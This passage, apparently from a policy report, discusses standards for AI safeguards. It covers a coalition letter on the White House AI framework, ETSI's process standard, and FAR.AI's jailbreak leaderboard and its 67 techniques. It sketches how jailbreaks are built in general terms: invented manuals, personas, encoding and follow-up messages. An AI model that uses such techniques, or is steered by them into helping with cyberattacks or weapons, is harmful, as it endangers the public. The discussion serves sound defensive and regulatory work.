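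In September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that some parts may need to stay secret. But the groups argue that the public can't hold the government to account for a process it can't see, that Congress needs the framework to legislate, and that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

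MLCommons keeps its jailbreak prompts secret, as there are good reasons to hide test questions, but it publishes its rules and definitions. The letter asks for similar disclosure of the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The government could reasonably withhold any thresholds that might reveal what it fears most, but withholding the rest seems hard to justify. A secret standard may help officials decide about a particular model, but other developers can't aim to meet it and other testers can't check whether officials applied it consistently.

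### Testing done, or a level reached

Most of these documents are process standards, which developers meet by taking steps such as testing the system, recording the results and publishing a disclosure policy. A performance standard instead sets a result the system must achieve, regardless of the developer's methods.

Suppose the accountancy firm is choosing between two email assistants, and both suppliers conform to ETSI's standard. One assistant sends out a client's file in 35% of forged conversations and the other in 1%. Both suppliers may have tested thoroughly and documented the results. The standard also requires them to manage the risks, but it sets no maximum leak rate, so the firm can't use conformity to tell the two products apart.

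FAR.AI launched its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on 29 July 2026, along with its leaderboard. The standard is the clearest attempt so far at a performance standard for jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes it as a shared minimum built from defences that developers already use. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a designated set should reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

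The designated set is the leaderboard's 67 techniques, which Timm and colleagues divide by function. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as asking the model to fill a gap in an invented technical manual. Twenty-one strengthen a strategy, for example by giving the model a persona. Seventeen disguise the content, for example by encoding it, and six are fixed follow-up messages. A tester can combine the techniques in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues have left attacks that adapt to a model's replies for a later version because, though powerful, they are often more complex and expensive.

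A model that passes may therefore still be insecure, and Timm and colleagues don't claim otherwise. If a model fails, attackers can jailbreak it in ways that other companies have already learned to prevent with publicly described defences, such as separate filters on the input, the model's reasoning and its output. So, like the small-change tests for image classifiers, the standard is much better at identifying bad safeguards than at certifying good ones.

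A fixed floor can also reveal a change that a process standard would not. When xAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the ten biological jailbreaks that an expert had found for the older model stopped working. In the other four domains, the newer model had a similar or larger number of universal jailbreaks. A record that xAI had tested both models would include these results only if xAI chose to add them.

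The minimum standard is imprecise. It requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" and forbids jailbreaks that work "reliably", and both terms are open to dispute. The leaderboard counts only jailbreaks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in a domain, but one that works on 60% would be reliable enough for most attackers. Testers can also try only a tiny sample of 100 million combinations. Because FAR.AI both sets the standard and does the testing, a regulator could rely on its tests only if other laboratories were able to repeat them.

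### Is it too early to standardise?

Part of the current case for standards is that they would let people compare safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. If two companies both say their safeguards are strong, a customer or a government has little way to tell who is right.

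Accountability is the other reason, and probably the stronger one. Without an outside standard, auditors can only check a company against rules it wrote for itself, as seems likely to happen under the White House accord. Waiting can also delay legal duties. The EU's duties for high-risk systems were postponed by more than a year, partly because standards were lacking, and during that time providers don't have to meet Article 15 at all.

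People who think it is too early to set a pass mark can point to problems with measurement. Researchers don't agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak, automated judges make large errors, and tests with the same name can give results that aren't comparable. A committee that set a pass mark today might well base it on an inaccurate judge. Rando and colleagues' doubts about evaluation would then apply to a legal threshold as well as to academic papers.

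This objection is much stronger against certifying models as secure than against setting a minimum standard, because measurement too crude to prove a model secure can still show that one is not. FAR.AI's judge missed many successful jailbreaks but rarely counted a failed one as a success. A model could therefore pass because the judge overlooked real jailbreaks, but it is very unlikely to fail by mistake, since failing requires a technique to succeed on more than three-quarters of the requests.

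The objection that standards are revised too slowly is harder to answer. By August 2026, ISO's red-teaming project had spent at least 15 months at the same early stage. Between April and November 2026, testers moved from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6.2 Astra. ETSI was much quicker. It completed an earlier specification on the same subject in April 2025, had a draft of the full standard by September, and adopted the final text in December, but it achieved this speed by keeping to general principles and closely following an existing British code. The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act, a law dated June 2024, will first apply almost three and a half years after that date.

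Even ETSI's standard was out of date in places when it came out. Its reading list, which isn't required for compliance, cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although NIST had published a new one earlier in 2025. It also includes a 2022 draft of NIST's risk framework alongside the final version. Old entries do little harm in an optional reading list, but a required list of attacks that was two years old would be close to useless, because developers would have blocked most of the attacks and attackers would have moved on to new ones.

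The third worry is that compliance will replace the search for vulnerabilities. This has already happened in some cases, such as the government chatbot in Ren and colleagues' study, which a risk expert tested against a list of sensitive terms. A performance standard can have the same effect. If a regulator adopted FAR.AI's 67 techniques as a legal test, developers would have a strong incentive to train their models against them and much less incentive to pay a red team to invent new ones. Testing random combinations of techniques makes this harder, but not impossible.

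These objections apply to some parts of a standard more than others. A good test report has to record the same things even after a model is replaced, and a standard can require a working address for vulnerability reports, a deadline for answering them and a retest after each major update without relying on a reliable judge. Standards bodies could settle these matters now, and ETSI has already settled some of them. They could also require testers to spend a share of their time on attacks that aren't on any list, and to report what they tried. An auditor could check whether testers had done this, but not how well they had done it.

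Lists of attacks and pass marks belong in separate, versioned documents that their maintainers can revise every few months, as MITRE does with ATLAS. FAR.AI says it will revise its standard periodically. A law could then require developers to meet the current version. But each revision would change companies' legal duties, and few legislatures would give a private laboratory the power to change them. Requiring a regulator to approve every version would restore some of the delay. Approving a new list of attacks should still take much less time than writing a new standard, provided that the regulator employs people who can judge the list's quality.
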